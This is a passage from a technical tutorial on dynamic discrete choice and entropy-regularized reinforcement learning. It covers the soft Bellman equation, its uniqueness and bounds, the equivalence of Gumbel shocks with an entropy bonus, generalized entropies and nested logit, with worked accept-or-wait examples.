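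Q(s,wait) is also no longer a single number. Waiting one period is worth 1.5 to someone who drew +2, since they could accept next time, and 0 to someone who drew −2. The likelihood no longer factors into per-period choice probabilities either. The probability of waiting in both of the first two periods is ½, but multiplying the two choice probabilities for that state would give ¼. An observer who wrongly assumed fresh shocks each period and watched 1,000 people for ten periods would count 500 acceptances in 5,500 decisions and estimate an acceptance rate of 9 percent. After 100 periods the estimate would be 1 percent, although nobody's behaviour had changed.

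Permanent differences can also exist alongside fresh shocks. Suppose that half the people accept with probability 0.8 in every period and the other half with probability 0.2. Each group has a constant acceptance rate, but the first group leaves faster, so the overall rate among those who remain falls from 50 percent to 32 and then 24 percent. The table shows how many people out of 1,000 accept in each of the first three periods.

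| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh shocks | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Permanent shocks | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Two permanent types with fresh shocks | 500 | 160 | 80 |

The first period does not distinguish the three cases.

Keane and Wolpin's 1997 model of young men's careers has the structure in the last row. Each man has permanent skills that the analyst can't see, and new shocks each year. As Aguirregabiria and Mira explain, conditional independence still holds among men of the same type. The analyst can therefore solve a separate Bellman equation for each type, compute the likelihood of a man's record given each type, and average these likelihoods, weighted by the type probabilities. The logarithm of this average does not separate into one choice term per period. If the transition probabilities are the same for every type, however, they are a common factor in the average,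 and the analyst can still estimate them first. Llull's statement that two-step estimation is no longer possible is too strong in that case.

### Shocks that change what happens next

Conditional independence also excludes fresh shocks that affect the next observed state. Aguirregabiria and Mira give the example of a retirement model in which shocks alter how much people value leisure. If these shocks are bouts of ill health, the assumption means they cannot affect a person's recorded health in the next period.

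In the accept-or-wait problem, keep the fresh shocks of +2 and −2, but suppose that the offer lapses if the agent waits after a bad draw and stays open if the agent waits after a good one. Then

V = ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5.

On a good draw, accepting is worth 3 and waiting is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the agent accepts. On a bad draw, the agent waits and the offer lapses. The observer therefore sees the offer lapse after every wait, even though it would lapse only half the time if everyone had to wait. If the observer used the recorded transitions to evaluate a ban on accepting in the first period, they would conclude that the ban makes the offer worthless, when it would actually be worth ½ × 0.75 = 0.375.

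The integrated value V(s) still exists in this example, because the next period's shocks are drawn anew. In general, the continuation value becomes Σ p(s′|s,ε,a) V(s′), so ε affects the choice through both the current payoff and the future. We can no longer write the agent's problem as a choice over Q(s,a) + ε(a), with shocks whose distribution is known in advance. The likelihood is still a product of choice and transition terms, but the transition terms now depend on the reward, because the reward affects which shocks lead the agent to take each action.

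### Shocks that multiply the reward

Finally, keep conditional independence and drop additive separability. Let accepting pay w × m, where w is the value of the offer and m is a fresh draw of 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. For w = 1 this is the same as the earlier offer with shocks of 0.8 in either direction, which the agent accepts half the time. If w rises to 3, the payoffs are 5.4 and 0.6, and accepting only on good draws gives

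V = ½ × 5.4 + ½ × 0.5V, so V = 3.6.

Waiting is worth 1.8, so the agent still accepts half the time. With the additive shocks, the agent would always accept an offer worth 3. Under multiplicative shocks, raising w raises every payoff in the same proportion, so the acceptance rate is one half for any positive w.

The reduction from (s,ε) to s works as before, since it depends only on conditional independence. Writing the payoff as w + w(m − 1) makes it look additive, but the spread of the shock w(m − 1) is proportional to w. The distribution g therefore changes whenever the reward does, so the same function G no longer describes choices at different values of w. If several actions have shocks like this and different rewards, their shocks have different scales, but log-sum-exp requires a common scale.

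Multiplicative shocks can also leave some actions with probability zero, even if the shocks are unbounded. If m can be any positive number and w is negative, the agent never accepts, while an additive Gumbel shock would sometimes be large enough to make accepting worthwhile. In Keane and Wolpin's model, the shocks multiply wages and are normal and correlated across occupations. The integrated values therefore have no closed form, so Keane and Wolpin approximate them by simulating shocks at some states and interpolating to the rest.

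## The soft Bellman equation and its properties

With Gumbel shocks, the agent in every state faces a logit choice among actions with values Q(s,a), and the soft Bellman equation determines those values. The equation has exactly one solution whenever β is below 1, and that solution changes smoothly with the reward.

### Three forms of the equation

In terms of V, with one unknown for each observed state, the equation is

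V(s) = σ log Σ exp( [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] / σ ).

We can instead put the log-sum-exp formula for V(s′) into the definition of Q(s,a). This gives an equation with one unknown for each state and action:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) [ σ log Σ exp(Q(s′,b)/σ) ],

where the sum in square brackets runs over the actions b available in s′.

The third form uses the choice probabilities and contains no log-sum-exp. Taking logs in the logit formula gives σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so

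V(s) = Q(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) for every action a.

The right-hand side is the same number for every action, so any weighted average of it over actions is also V(s). With the choice probabilities as weights, and with Q(s,a) written out,

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

The term −σ log π(a|s) is the mean shock to action a when a is chosen, and its average over actions, weighted by π(a|s), is σ times the entropy of the choice.

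*SBEED* (2017), a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm, proves the converse. Suppose V and π satisfy V(s) = Q(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) for every state and action, where Q is defined from V in the usual way. Then π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/σ). Since the probabilities sum to 1, Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ) = exp(V(s)/σ), and taking logs gives the soft Bellman equation V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

The averaged equation alone does not imply this, because it has a solution V for any fixed policy π. That V solves the soft Bellman equation only if π is also the logit policy that V implies. In the accept-or-wait problem with an offer worth 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 1, fixing both probabilities at ½ gives V = 1.591, slightly below the soft Bellman solution of 1.598.

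Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, describe the versions of the ordinary Bellman equation as one loop with different starting points. Starting from V, we average over next states, discount, and add the reward to get Q, then take the maximum over actions to return to V. Replacing the maximum with log-sum-exp gives the soft equations. A program can therefore solve whichever version is most convenient and compute the others from it by following the loop.

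### Why there is exactly one solution

For the ordinary Bellman equation, the proof relied on the fact that a maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Log-sum-exp has the same property. Write L(x) for the log-sum-exp of the numbers x(a). Raising any x(a) raises L(x), and adding a constant c to all of them adds c to L(x), because the factor exp(c/σ) comes out of the sum. Now suppose x(a) and y(a) differ by at most D for every action. Then x(a) ≤ y(a) + D, so

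L(x) ≤ L(y + D) = L(y) + D.

Swapping x and y gives L(y) ≤ L(x) + D, so L(x) and L(y) differ by at most D.

The rest of the earlier proof carries over, so applying the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation to any two guesses at V shrinks the largest gap between them to at most β times what it was. If the rewards are bounded and β is below 1, there is exactly one bounded solution, and repeated application converges to it from any starting guess. Kang proves this for the Q form. The proof doesn't depend on the shocks being Gumbel, because the expected maximum G has the same two properties for any shocks with finite means.

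In the accept-or-wait problem with σ = 1, iterating from V = 10 gives 5.018, 2.709, 1.886, 1.665 and 1.613. The error falls by more than half each time because V affects the value of only one of the two actions. With β = 0.99, the general bound guarantees that the error falls by a factor of 1,000 only after 688 steps.

### The accept-or-wait problem in closed form

This example is small enough to solve exactly. For any σ, the equation is

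V = σ log( exp(1/σ) + exp(V/(2σ)) ).

Let y = exp(V/(2σ)). Dividing by σ and exponentiating turns the equation into a quadratic, y² = exp(1/σ) + y. Its positive root is

y = ( 1 + √(1 + 4 exp(1/σ)) ) / 2,

and V = 2σ log y. The probability of waiting is y/y² = 1/y, so the agent accepts with probability 1 − 1/y.

For σ = 1, y is 2.223, which reproduces the earlier V of 1.598 and acceptance probability of 0.550. For σ = 0.5, y is 3.264, V is 1.183 and the acceptance probability is 0.694.

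### How far soft values lie above ordinary ones

Let n be the number of actions and let x* be the largest of the x(a). The sum Σ exp(x(a)/σ) contains the term exp(x*/σ) and has n terms, none of them larger than that one. Taking logs and multiplying by σ gives

x* ≤ L(x) ≤ x* + σ log n.

The upper bound holds with equality if all the x(a) are equal, which is when the agent gains most from being able to pick the best shock.

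In a sequential problem these gains accumulate. Let D be the largest amount by which the soft value of a state exceeds its ordinary value, and let n now be the largest number of actions in any state. Each soft Q(s,a) is at most βD above the ordinary one, and log-sum-exp adds at most σ log n to the maximum. Hence D ≤ βD + σ log n, or

D ≤ σ log n / (1 − β).

Soft values are also never below ordinary ones, because log-sum-exp is never below the maximum. For Q(s,a), which contains no current shock, the bound on the gap is β times as large. Kamanchi, Diddigi and Bhatnagar (2019) prove the bound for Q in *Second Order Value Iteration in Reinforcement Learning*.

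With two actions and σ = 1, the largest possible gap in V is 1.386 for β = 0.5 but 69.3 for β = 0.99. A σ that is small relative to the one-period reward can therefore have a large effect on V. The gap equals this maximum if all actions always have the same rewards and consequences. It is smaller in the accept-or-wait problem because the two actions are not equally good and there are no more shocks after accepting.

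| σ | V | Upper bound on V | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.001 | 1.139 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 1.183 | 1.693 | 0.694 |
| 1 | 1.598 | 2.386 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 2.521 | 3.773 | 0.468 |
| 10 | 10.186 | 14.863 | 0.399 |

### Very small and very large shocks

As σ falls to zero, the bound on the gap falls to zero, so V and Q approach their ordinary values. If one action is strictly best in a state, the probability of choosing it approaches 1.

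Ties are an exception. Suppose the offer is worth 0, so that without shocks the agent is indifferent between accepting and waiting. The quadratic becomes y² = 1 + y, which no longer involves σ. Its positive root is the golden ratio, 1.618, so the agent accepts with probability 0.382 rather than ½, however small the shocks are. The agent favors waiting because V is 0.962σ, which makes waiting worth 0.481σ, while accepting is worth 0. This difference shrinks in proportion to the shocks, so the probability stays the same.

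Some economists add Gumbel shocks to a model purely to make it easier to solve. Iskhakov, Jørgensen and colleagues (2017), in *The endogenous grid method for discrete-continuous dynamic choice models*, study workers who decide every year how much to consume and whether to retire for good. Without shocks, the value function has a kink at the wealth level where a worker is indifferent between working and retiring. Workers anticipate this kink, which creates another one in the year before, and the kinks accumulate as the solution proceeds backwards from the end of life. With shocks, workers can predict only the probability that they will retire, which smooths out many of the kinks. Iskhakov and colleagues prove that the error from this smoothing has a uniform bound and vanishes as σ goes to zero. In their simulations, a suitable σ let them use about a tenth as many grid points with little loss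 of accuracy in the estimated preferences.

For large σ, it helps to divide the whole equation by σ. Writing U = V/σ,

U(s) = log Σ exp( r(s,a)/σ + β Σ p(s′|s,a) U(s′) ).

Choices therefore depend on the reward only through r/σ, which is why the bus replication could report the cost of a new engine only as a multiple of σ. As σ grows, r/σ goes to zero, and the agent behaves like someone who receives no rewards, only shocks of scale 1.

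As the shocks become very large, the policy becomes uniform if every state offers the same number n of actions forever, because U is then log n/(1 − β) everywhere and no action leads to a better future than another. Rawat and Rust write that the policy becomes uniform, but this is not true in general. In the accept-or-wait problem, the acceptance probability tends to 0.382, the same as for an offer worth 0, because an offer worth 1 is negligible beside very large shocks. Waiting is more likely than accepting because it gives the agent another choice next period, with new shocks to choose between.

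### The gradient and the likelihood

Differentiating log-sum-exp with respect to one of its arguments gives

∂L(x)/∂x(a) = σ × (1/σ) exp(x(a)/σ) / Σ exp(x(b)/σ) = π(a).

The gradient of the log-sum-exp function with respect to the action values is the vector of logit choice probabilities. This is the Gumbel case of the general rule that the derivative of the expected maximum with respect to an action's value is the probability of choosing that action.

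It follows that we can differentiate the solution of the soft Bellman equation. Suppose the reward depends smoothly on some parameters θ, such as the cost of an engine. The implicit function theorem guarantees that the solution of a smooth system of equations changes smoothly with θ, provided the derivative of the system with respect to the unknowns is an invertible matrix. If we move everything to one side, the derivative with respect to V is

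I − βP, where P(s,s′) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′|s,a).

Here I is the identity matrix and P contains the probabilities of moving from one observed state to another under the logit policy. No row of P sums to more than 1, so the series I + βP + β²P² + … converges to the inverse of I − βP. Therefore V is differentiable in θ, and so are Q, the choice probabilities and the log-likelihood. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) extends the result to cases where the reward and the transition probabilities are unknown functions, for any fixed σ above zero.

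The inverse also gives the derivative of V with respect to a parameter θ. If θ affects only the reward, ∂V(s)/∂θ is the expected discounted sum of ∂r/∂θ along the agent's future path. In the accept-or-wait problem with σ = 1, the expected discounted number of acceptances is 0.710, so a small increase in the value of the offer raises V by 0.710 times that increase. The agent also accepts the better offer more often, but this has no first-order effect on V because the agent was already choosing optimally.

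We can now return to the ten people of whom seven accept and three wait. Without shocks, the likelihood was zero for every value of the offer w except w = 0. With σ = 1, it is π⁷(1 − π)³, where π is the probability of accepting, and this is a smooth function of w with its peak at π = 0.7. The quadratic for a general offer is y² − y = exp(w), and y = 1/(1 − π), so

w = log( π/(1 − π)² ) = log(0.7/0.09) = 2.051.

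A static logit, which ignores the future, would give log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The dynamic estimate is higher because waiting also has value, so the offer must be worth more for 70 percent of people to accept it.

### Solving the equation faster

The gradient also leads to a faster method of solution. Newton's method replaces the right-hand side of an equation with its tangent at the current guess, solves the resulting linear equation, and repeats. For the soft Bellman equation, the tangent is the policy form,

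Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − σ log π(a|s) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

with π held fixed at the logit probabilities from the current guess. Both expressions have the same value at that guess, and both have slope βP. Each Newton step thus finds the value of a fixed policy, and the next step updates the policy. Rawat and Rust call this soft policy iteration. Starting from V = 0 in the accept-or-wait problem with σ = 1, it gives 1.517, 1.597 and 1.598.

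Kamanchi and colleagues used Newton's method on the Q form to approximate the solutions of ordinary decision problems. On 100 random problems with 10 states, 5 actions and β = 0.9, the method converged in about three steps. The remaining error came from the smoothing and averaged 1.729 with σ = 0.2 and 0.059 with σ = 1/35, well within the theoretical bounds of 2.90 and 0.41. Ordinary value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, still had an average error of 0.102 after 50 steps. However, the step counts overstate the advantage of Newton's method, because each of its steps requires solving a system of 50 linear equations.

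### The mean of the shocks

So far the shocks have had mean zero. If their mean is m instead, the expected maximum rises by m, and the equation becomes

V(s) = m + σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

Adding m to every shock has the same effect on the agent as adding m to the reward for every action in every state where shocks arrive. This can change the agent's behaviour only if its actions affect how many shocks are still to come.

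If shocks arrive every period forever, every V(s) rises by m + βm + β²m + … = m/(1 − β), and every Q(s,a) rises by βm/(1 − β). The differences in Q between actions stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too. Kang gives this result for shocks of scale 1. The choice probabilities also stay the same if the problem ends on a fixed date, because the shift is smaller when fewer periods remain but is the same for every action on any given date.

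The accept-or-wait problem is the exception we have already met: because accepting ends the supply of shocks, moving their location to 0 lowers the probability of accepting from 0.550 to 0.454. With σ = 1, m is then 0.577, and the equation becomes

V = 0.577 + log( e + exp(V/2) ).

The solution is V = 2.366, an increase of 0.768. The increase would have been 1.154 if shocks had continued after acceptance. Waiting is now worth 1.183 instead of 0.799, while accepting is still worth 1.

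Suppose instead that after accepting, the agent has a single idle action and receives one shock on it each period. The extra mean adds 0.577 to the value of both accepting and waiting, and the probability of accepting returns to 0.550. But if the agent has two idle actions, each with its own shock, the probability of accepting is 0.653 even when the shocks have mean zero, because choosing the better of two shocks is worth log 2 every period, although neither action does anything. Representing the end of a problem as a state with several dummy actions therefore changes the solution, unless the program sets the value of that state to zero.

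Sargent and Stachurski make a small mistake with Euler's constant. They assume Gumbel shocks with location 0, but their formula for the distribution of the maximum subtracts 0.577 from its location. With only one action, the formula would give the shock a different distribution from the one they assumed. Their Bellman equation is correct for mean-zero shocks but not for the shocks they assume. The mistake doesn't affect choices in their model, because every action is always available and the problem never ends.

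Centring the shocks matters in models of route choice. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, model a traveller who picks one stretch of road after another until reaching the destination, where the value is zero. They subtract Euler's constant from the shocks to give them mean zero. One of their examples has three routes of equal length, two of which have one more stretch of road than the third. With mean-zero shocks and a common scale, each route has probability 1/3. If the shocks had location 0, each additional stretch would multiply a route's relative probability by exp(0.577) = 1.78, so the route with fewer stretches would have probability 0.22 and the other two 0.39 each.

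### Problems without discounting

Route-choice models usually set β = 1, since a trip is short and ends at the destination. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) describes an advantage of this choice. If each action leads to one known next state and all shocks have the same scale, exponentiating the soft Bellman equation gives

exp(V(s)/σ) = Σ exp(r(s,a)/σ) exp(V(s′)/σ),

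where s′ is the state to which a leads. This is a linear system in the unknowns exp(V(s)/σ), which a computer can solve directly. Mai and colleagues let the scale vary between stretches of road, which makes the system nonlinear, and so they solve it by iteration. Either way, the values depend on the destination, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice methods, counts the need to solve a separate problem for each destination among the main limitations of these models on large networks.

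The contraction proof no longer applies when β = 1, because multiplying a gap by 1 does not shrink it. A solution may not exist. In the accept-or-wait problem with σ = 1, exponentiating the equation gives exp(V) = e + exp(V), which no finite V satisfies. The agent loses nothing by waiting for an arbitrarily large shock in favour of accepting, so the value of the problem is infinite.

Suppose waiting costs c per period. The equation becomes exp(V) = e + exp(V − c), which has the solution

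V = 1 − log(1 − exp(−c))

for any positive c, and the agent accepts with probability 1 − exp(−c). If the shocks have location 0, a solution exists only if c exceeds 0.577, since otherwise the average shock pays for the wait.

Mai and colleagues assume that every stretch of road before the destination has negative utility, but this does not guarantee a solution. If the agent has two separate ways of waiting, each with utility −c and its own mean-zero shock, the equation is exp(V) = e + 2 exp(V − c). It has a solution only if c is greater than log 2, or about 0.693. When c is log 2 or less, the agent gains at least as much each period from choosing between the two ways of waiting as it loses by waiting.

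## Why the chosen shocks average to an entropy bonus

When the soft Bellman equation is written in terms of the choice probabilities, it contains σ times the entropy of the agent's choice. In the Rust model this term comes from the shocks. An agent who received no shocks but earned this term as a bonus every period would have the same values and choice probabilities as the agent in the Rust model.

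### Log-sum-exp as a maximum over probabilities

Let q be any list of probabilities, one for each action. Its entropy is H(q) = −Σ q(a) log q(a), which is 0 if q puts all its weight on one action and reaches its maximum, log n, if q spreads the weight equally over n actions. The variational identity is

σ log Σ exp(x(a)/σ) = max over q of [ Σ q(a)x(a) + σH(q) ],

and the logit probabilities are the only q that attain the maximum. Kang proves this with a Lagrange multiplier. A different proof also shows how much any other q loses.

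Write L for the log-sum-exp and π for the logit probabilities, so that x(a) = L + σ log π(a). Substituting this for x(a) gives

Σ q(a)x(a) + σH(q) = L − σ Σ q(a) log( q(a)/π(a) ).

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from π, which measures how far q is from π. It is never negative. Since log z is at most z − 1, the negative of the divergence, which is the sum of q(a) log(π(a)/q(a)) over actions with positive q(a), is at most the sum of π(a) − q(a) over the same actions, and that sum is at most 0. The divergence is zero only when q = π. The best value is therefore L, and any other q falls short by σ times its divergence from π.

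In the earlier example, with utilities 1 and 0 and σ = 1, L is 1.313. Always taking the first action gives a utility of 1 and no entropy, for a total of 1. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives an expected utility of 0.5 plus an entropy of 0.693, or 1.193. The logit probabilities give an expected utility of 0.731 plus an entropy of 0.582, which equals L.

### An agent with an entropy bonus

Now consider an agent who has no shocks and chooses a policy π to maximize

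E[ r(s₀,a₀) + σH(π(·|s₀)) + β( r(s₁,a₁) + σH(π(·|s₁)) ) + … ].

With Q(s,a) defined from V in the usual way, the Bellman equation for this problem is

V(s) = max over q of [ Σ q(a)Q(s,a) + σH(q) ].

In each state, this is the maximization in the variational identity, with Q(s,a) in place of x(a). So V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), and the maximizing q is the logit policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) derives the soft Bellman equation this way for any positive entropy weight.

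The one-period identity also gives the loss over the whole future. An agent that follows a policy other than the logit policy loses σ times the divergence between the two, measured from its own policy to the logit policy, in each state it reaches. Its total loss is the expected discounted sum of these amounts. In the accept-or-wait problem with an offer worth 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 1, accepting half the time loses 0.0051 in each period that the offer is open. The expected discounted number of such periods is 4/3, so the total loss is 0.0067. This is the gap between the soft Bellman solution of 1.598 and the value of 1.591 found earlier for the fifty-fifty policy.

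Kang's theorem covers two agents with the same finite set of actions, transition probabilities, bounded rewards and β below 1. If one receives independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero and scale 1, and the other receives an entropy bonus with weight 1, both have the same Q and the same policy. If they also start from the same distribution of states, their recorded states and actions have the same joint distribution. The theorem extends to any σ, because we can divide all rewards and values by σ. In *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, Mai and Jaillet (2020) credit Ermon and colleagues with recognizing the equivalence for problems with a fixed end date, in a 2015 study of migratory herders in East Africa. Mai and Jaillet extend it to problems without a fixed end date.

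The shock scale must equal the entropy weight. In the accept-or-wait problem, an agent with shocks of scale 1 accepts with probability 0.550, while an agent with an entropy weight of 2 accepts with probability 0.468.

The shocks must also have mean zero. When only one action is available, the entropy bonus is zero, so the shock must add zero on average. With any other mean, the agent with shocks and the agent with the entropy bonus can behave differently if an action ends the problem, as accepting does in our example.

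Both models give the records the same distribution, so a researcher who makes the same assumptions about r, p and β will infer the same rewards from either. For this reason, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026) conclude in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* that the distinction between random utility and deliberate randomization is not a critical difference between the two literatures.

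### Entropy as the average shock

The agents match because the shock on a chosen action averages −σ log π(a|s), and averaging this over the agent's choices gives σH(π(·|s)). The entropy bonus therefore equals the average shock that the agent in the Rust model receives by choosing well. In the accept-or-wait problem, the shock averages 0.598 when the agent accepts and 0.799 when it waits, so the overall average is 0.550 × 0.598 + 0.450 × 0.799 = 0.688. The table splits V into its parts, first for one period and then for the agent's whole future.

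| | This period | Whole future, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from accepting | 0.550 | 0.710 |
| Average shock, or entropy bonus | 0.688 | 0.888 |
| Value of continuing | 0.359 | included above |
| Total, before rounding | 1.598 | 1.598 |

Rawat and Rust divide Q in the same way, into a part from rewards and a part from shocks. Waiting is worth 0.799, of which 0.355 comes from the chance of accepting later and 0.444, more than half, comes from future shocks that the agent has not yet seen.

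Entropy has a similar meaning for probabilities that are not optimal. Suppose an agent with mean-zero Gumbel shocks has to take each action a with overall frequency q(a), but may use the shocks to decide when to take it. How large can its average shock be? For any numbers x(a), no rule can make the average of x(a) + ε(a) larger than the log-sum-exp of the x(a). The average shock is therefore at most

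σ log Σ exp(x(a)/σ) − Σ q(a)x(a).

If x(a) = σ log q(a), the log-sum-exp is σ log Σ q(a) = 0, so the bound is σH(q). The agent attains this bound by always taking the action with the highest σ log q(a) + ε(a), which produces the frequencies q. So σH(q) is the largest average shock available to an agent who must choose with frequencies q.

An agent who ignores the shocks and tosses a coin receives an average shock of zero. In the accept-or-wait problem, this agent gets 2/3. To get 1.591 while accepting half the time, an agent must accept when the shocks favour accepting.

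### Other shocks and other bonuses

Every shock distribution with finite means has a bonus of this kind, though it is usually not the entropy. Take any continuous joint distribution of shocks, and let G(x) again be the expected maximum, whose gradient gives the choice probabilities. For given shocks, the maximum is a convex function of x, and averaging over the shocks keeps it convex. We can now define the convex conjugate of G,

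G*(q) = max over x of [ Σ q(a)x(a) − G(x) ],

and recover G from it:

G(x) = max over q of [ Σ q(a)x(a) − G*(q) ].

The proof of the second equation starts from the definition of G*, which implies that G*(q) is at least Σ q(a)x(a) − G(x) for every x and q. Hence G(x) is at least Σ q(a)x(a) − G*(q). The two are equal when q is the vector of choice probabilities at x. The expression that defines G*(q) is concave, and for this q its gradient is zero at x, so x attains the maximum. The agent with shocks therefore chooses like an agent without shocks who receives a bonus of −G*(q).

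Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) used a result of this type in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* to study how players learn in games. They showed that any additive random-utility model has the same choice probabilities as some deterministic model in which payoffs depend nonlinearly on the probabilities. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) call −G* a generalized entropy and use such entropies to measure the cost of acquiring information. They assume that the shocks have finite means and a continuous joint distribution that covers all possible values.

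For Gumbel shocks with mean zero, −G*(q) is σH(q). For other shocks, −G*(q) is still the average shock on the chosen action, a result that Fosgerau and colleagues credit to Chiong, Galichon and Shum's *Duality in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2016). This follows from writing G(x) as the average utility of the chosen action plus its average shock, and comparing that with the formula for G in terms of G*. For the normal shocks we compared with logit earlier, which had the same variance as Gumbel shocks of scale 1, the choice probabilities were 0.709 and 0.291. The average shock on the chosen action was 0.622, but the ordinary entropy of these probabilities is 0.603, so an agent whose bonus is the ordinary entropy would not reproduce the normal model exactly.

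In a sequence of choices, G replaces log-sum-exp in every state. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) starts with the bonus instead of the shocks, subtracting a regularizer Ω(q) from the agent's payoff in each state. If Ω is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere, the agent has a unique optimal policy, given by the gradient of the conjugate Ω*. The Bellman equation is then V(s) = Ω*(Q(s,·)), and each application still multiplies the error by at most β.

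None of this requires shocks. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) derives the gradient rule for choice probabilities from convexity alone. *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026) proves that a finite, continuous and strictly convex regularizer guarantees unique choice probabilities.

Geist and colleagues also bound how much ordinary reward an agent gives up for its bonus. If Ω lies between two numbers L and U, the agent's reward is at most (U − L)/(1 − β) below the best attainable. For the entropy bonus this bound is σ log n/(1 − β), which is 1.386 in the accept-or-wait problem with σ = 1. The actual loss is much smaller, at 0.290, since the agent collects discounted rewards of 0.710 when it could have had 1.

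Reinforcement learning researchers often penalize an agent by σ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its policy from a reference policy π₀. This is equivalent to giving the agent an entropy bonus and adding σ log π₀(a|s) to its reward, so the matching shocks are still Gumbel and only the reward differs. Mai and Jaillet describe this equivalence but print the wrong formula, which subtracts σπ₀(a|s) from the reward instead of adding σ log π₀(a|s).

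### Nested logit

Nested logit, a common alternative to the logit model, allows some options to have correlated shocks. Suppose a commuter can go by car, red bus or blue bus, and all three have utility 0. Logit with independent Gumbel shocks gives each option a probability of 1/3, even though most things that make one bus attractive on a given day would also apply to the other. Nested logit puts the two buses in a group, or nest, with a parameter ζ between 0 and 1. Their shocks are independent when ζ = 1 and become identical as ζ approaches 0.

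Fosgerau and colleagues derive the generalized entropy for this model. For shocks of overall scale 1, we can rearrange it as

H(nests) + Σ ζ(g) q(g) H(options within g),

where the sum runs over nests g, and q(g) is the total probability of a nest. The uncertainty about which nest the agent will choose counts in full, while the uncertainty within a nest counts only in proportion to ζ. This makes sense if we think of entropy as an average shock, because choosing the better of two similar shocks gains the agent less than choosing the better of two independent ones.

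With ζ = 0.5 for the buses, the car has probability 0.414 and each bus 0.293. The choice between car and bus contributes 0.678 to the bonus, and the choice between buses contributes 0.5 × 0.586 × 0.693 = 0.203. The total bonus is 0.881, compared with log 3, or 1.099, in the logit model.

Independent shocks can sometimes reproduce nested logit. In the car-and-bus example, we can subtract the common part of the two bus shocks from the utility of all three options without changing their ranking. The three shocks are then independent but no longer identically distributed, because the car's shock becomes more spread out.

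Independent shocks cannot reproduce the shock differences in two nests of two options each when both nests have the same ζ below 1. The difference between two shocks has variance ζ²π²/3 if they are in the same nest and π²/3 if they are in separate nests, where π is the number 3.14159... If all four shocks were independent, the variance of each difference would be the sum of the two shocks' variances. Adding the two pairs within nests would then give 2ζ²π²/3 for the total of the four shock variances, but adding two pairs across nests that cover all four shocks would give 2π²/3. These totals would have to be equal, which is impossible when ζ is below 1.

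### Bonuses that shocks cannot reproduce

With only two actions, any strictly convex regularizer of the kind above corresponds to some shock distribution. The probability of choosing the first action depends only on its utility advantage over the second, and it rises from 0 to 1 as that advantage grows. As a function of the advantage, this probability is therefore the distribution function of some random variable, and adding a suitable shock to just one action's utility reproduces it.

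For example, Geist and colleagues discuss a regularizer based on Tsallis entropy, which gives the bonus ½(1 − Σ q(a)²). With two actions whose utilities differ by z, the first action has probability (1 + z)/2 for z between −1 and 1, and probability 0 or 1 beyond that range. A shock on the first action, uniform between −1 and 1, gives the same choice probabilities. With this bonus, V is 1.072 in the accept-or-wait problem, and the agent accepts with probability 0.732. The agent always accepts an offer worth 2 or more, so a single recorded wait on such an offer would again make the likelihood zero.

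No two independent, identically distributed shocks can produce these choices. Their difference would have to be uniform between −1 and 1, and the characteristic function of that distribution is sin(t)/t, which is −0.189 at t = 4. But we saw that the characteristic function of such a difference is |c(t)|², which cannot be negative.

With three or more actions, independent shocks fail even if their distributions differ. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the characteristic functions of three of the shocks, and write a bar for the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part. Then

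(c₁c̄₂)(c₂c̄₃) = |c₂|² (c₁c̄₃).

Each product in round brackets is the characteristic function of a difference between two shocks, so each must equal sin(t)/t. Dividing out one of these factors gives |c₂|² = sin(t)/t, which is again impossible at t = 4.

Some regularizers have no counterpart among correlated shocks either. Suppose a person chooses among coffee, tea and milk, all with the same utility, and receives the bonus

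H(q) − 3(q(coffee) − q(tea))².

The second term penalizes unequal probabilities for coffee and tea. With this penalty, raising the utility of tea by a small amount d also raises the probability of coffee, by about 0.022d. If the randomness came from shocks, raising the utility of tea could not make coffee more likely.

Fosgerau and colleagues give another example of a function that is not a generalized entropy, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. With this sum as the bonus, each action has probability 1/(λ − x(a)), where λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 0 and D is worth 4. If only A and D are available, A has probability 0.191. Adding B lowers this to 0.180, and then adding C lowers it to 0.167, so the first addition reduces A's probability by 0.011 and the second by 0.013.

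Under any fixed distribution of shocks, A could not lose more to C when B is present than when B is absent, because anyone who would switch from A to C with B present would also switch without it. Since B and C are interchangeable here, the second loss could be no larger than the first.

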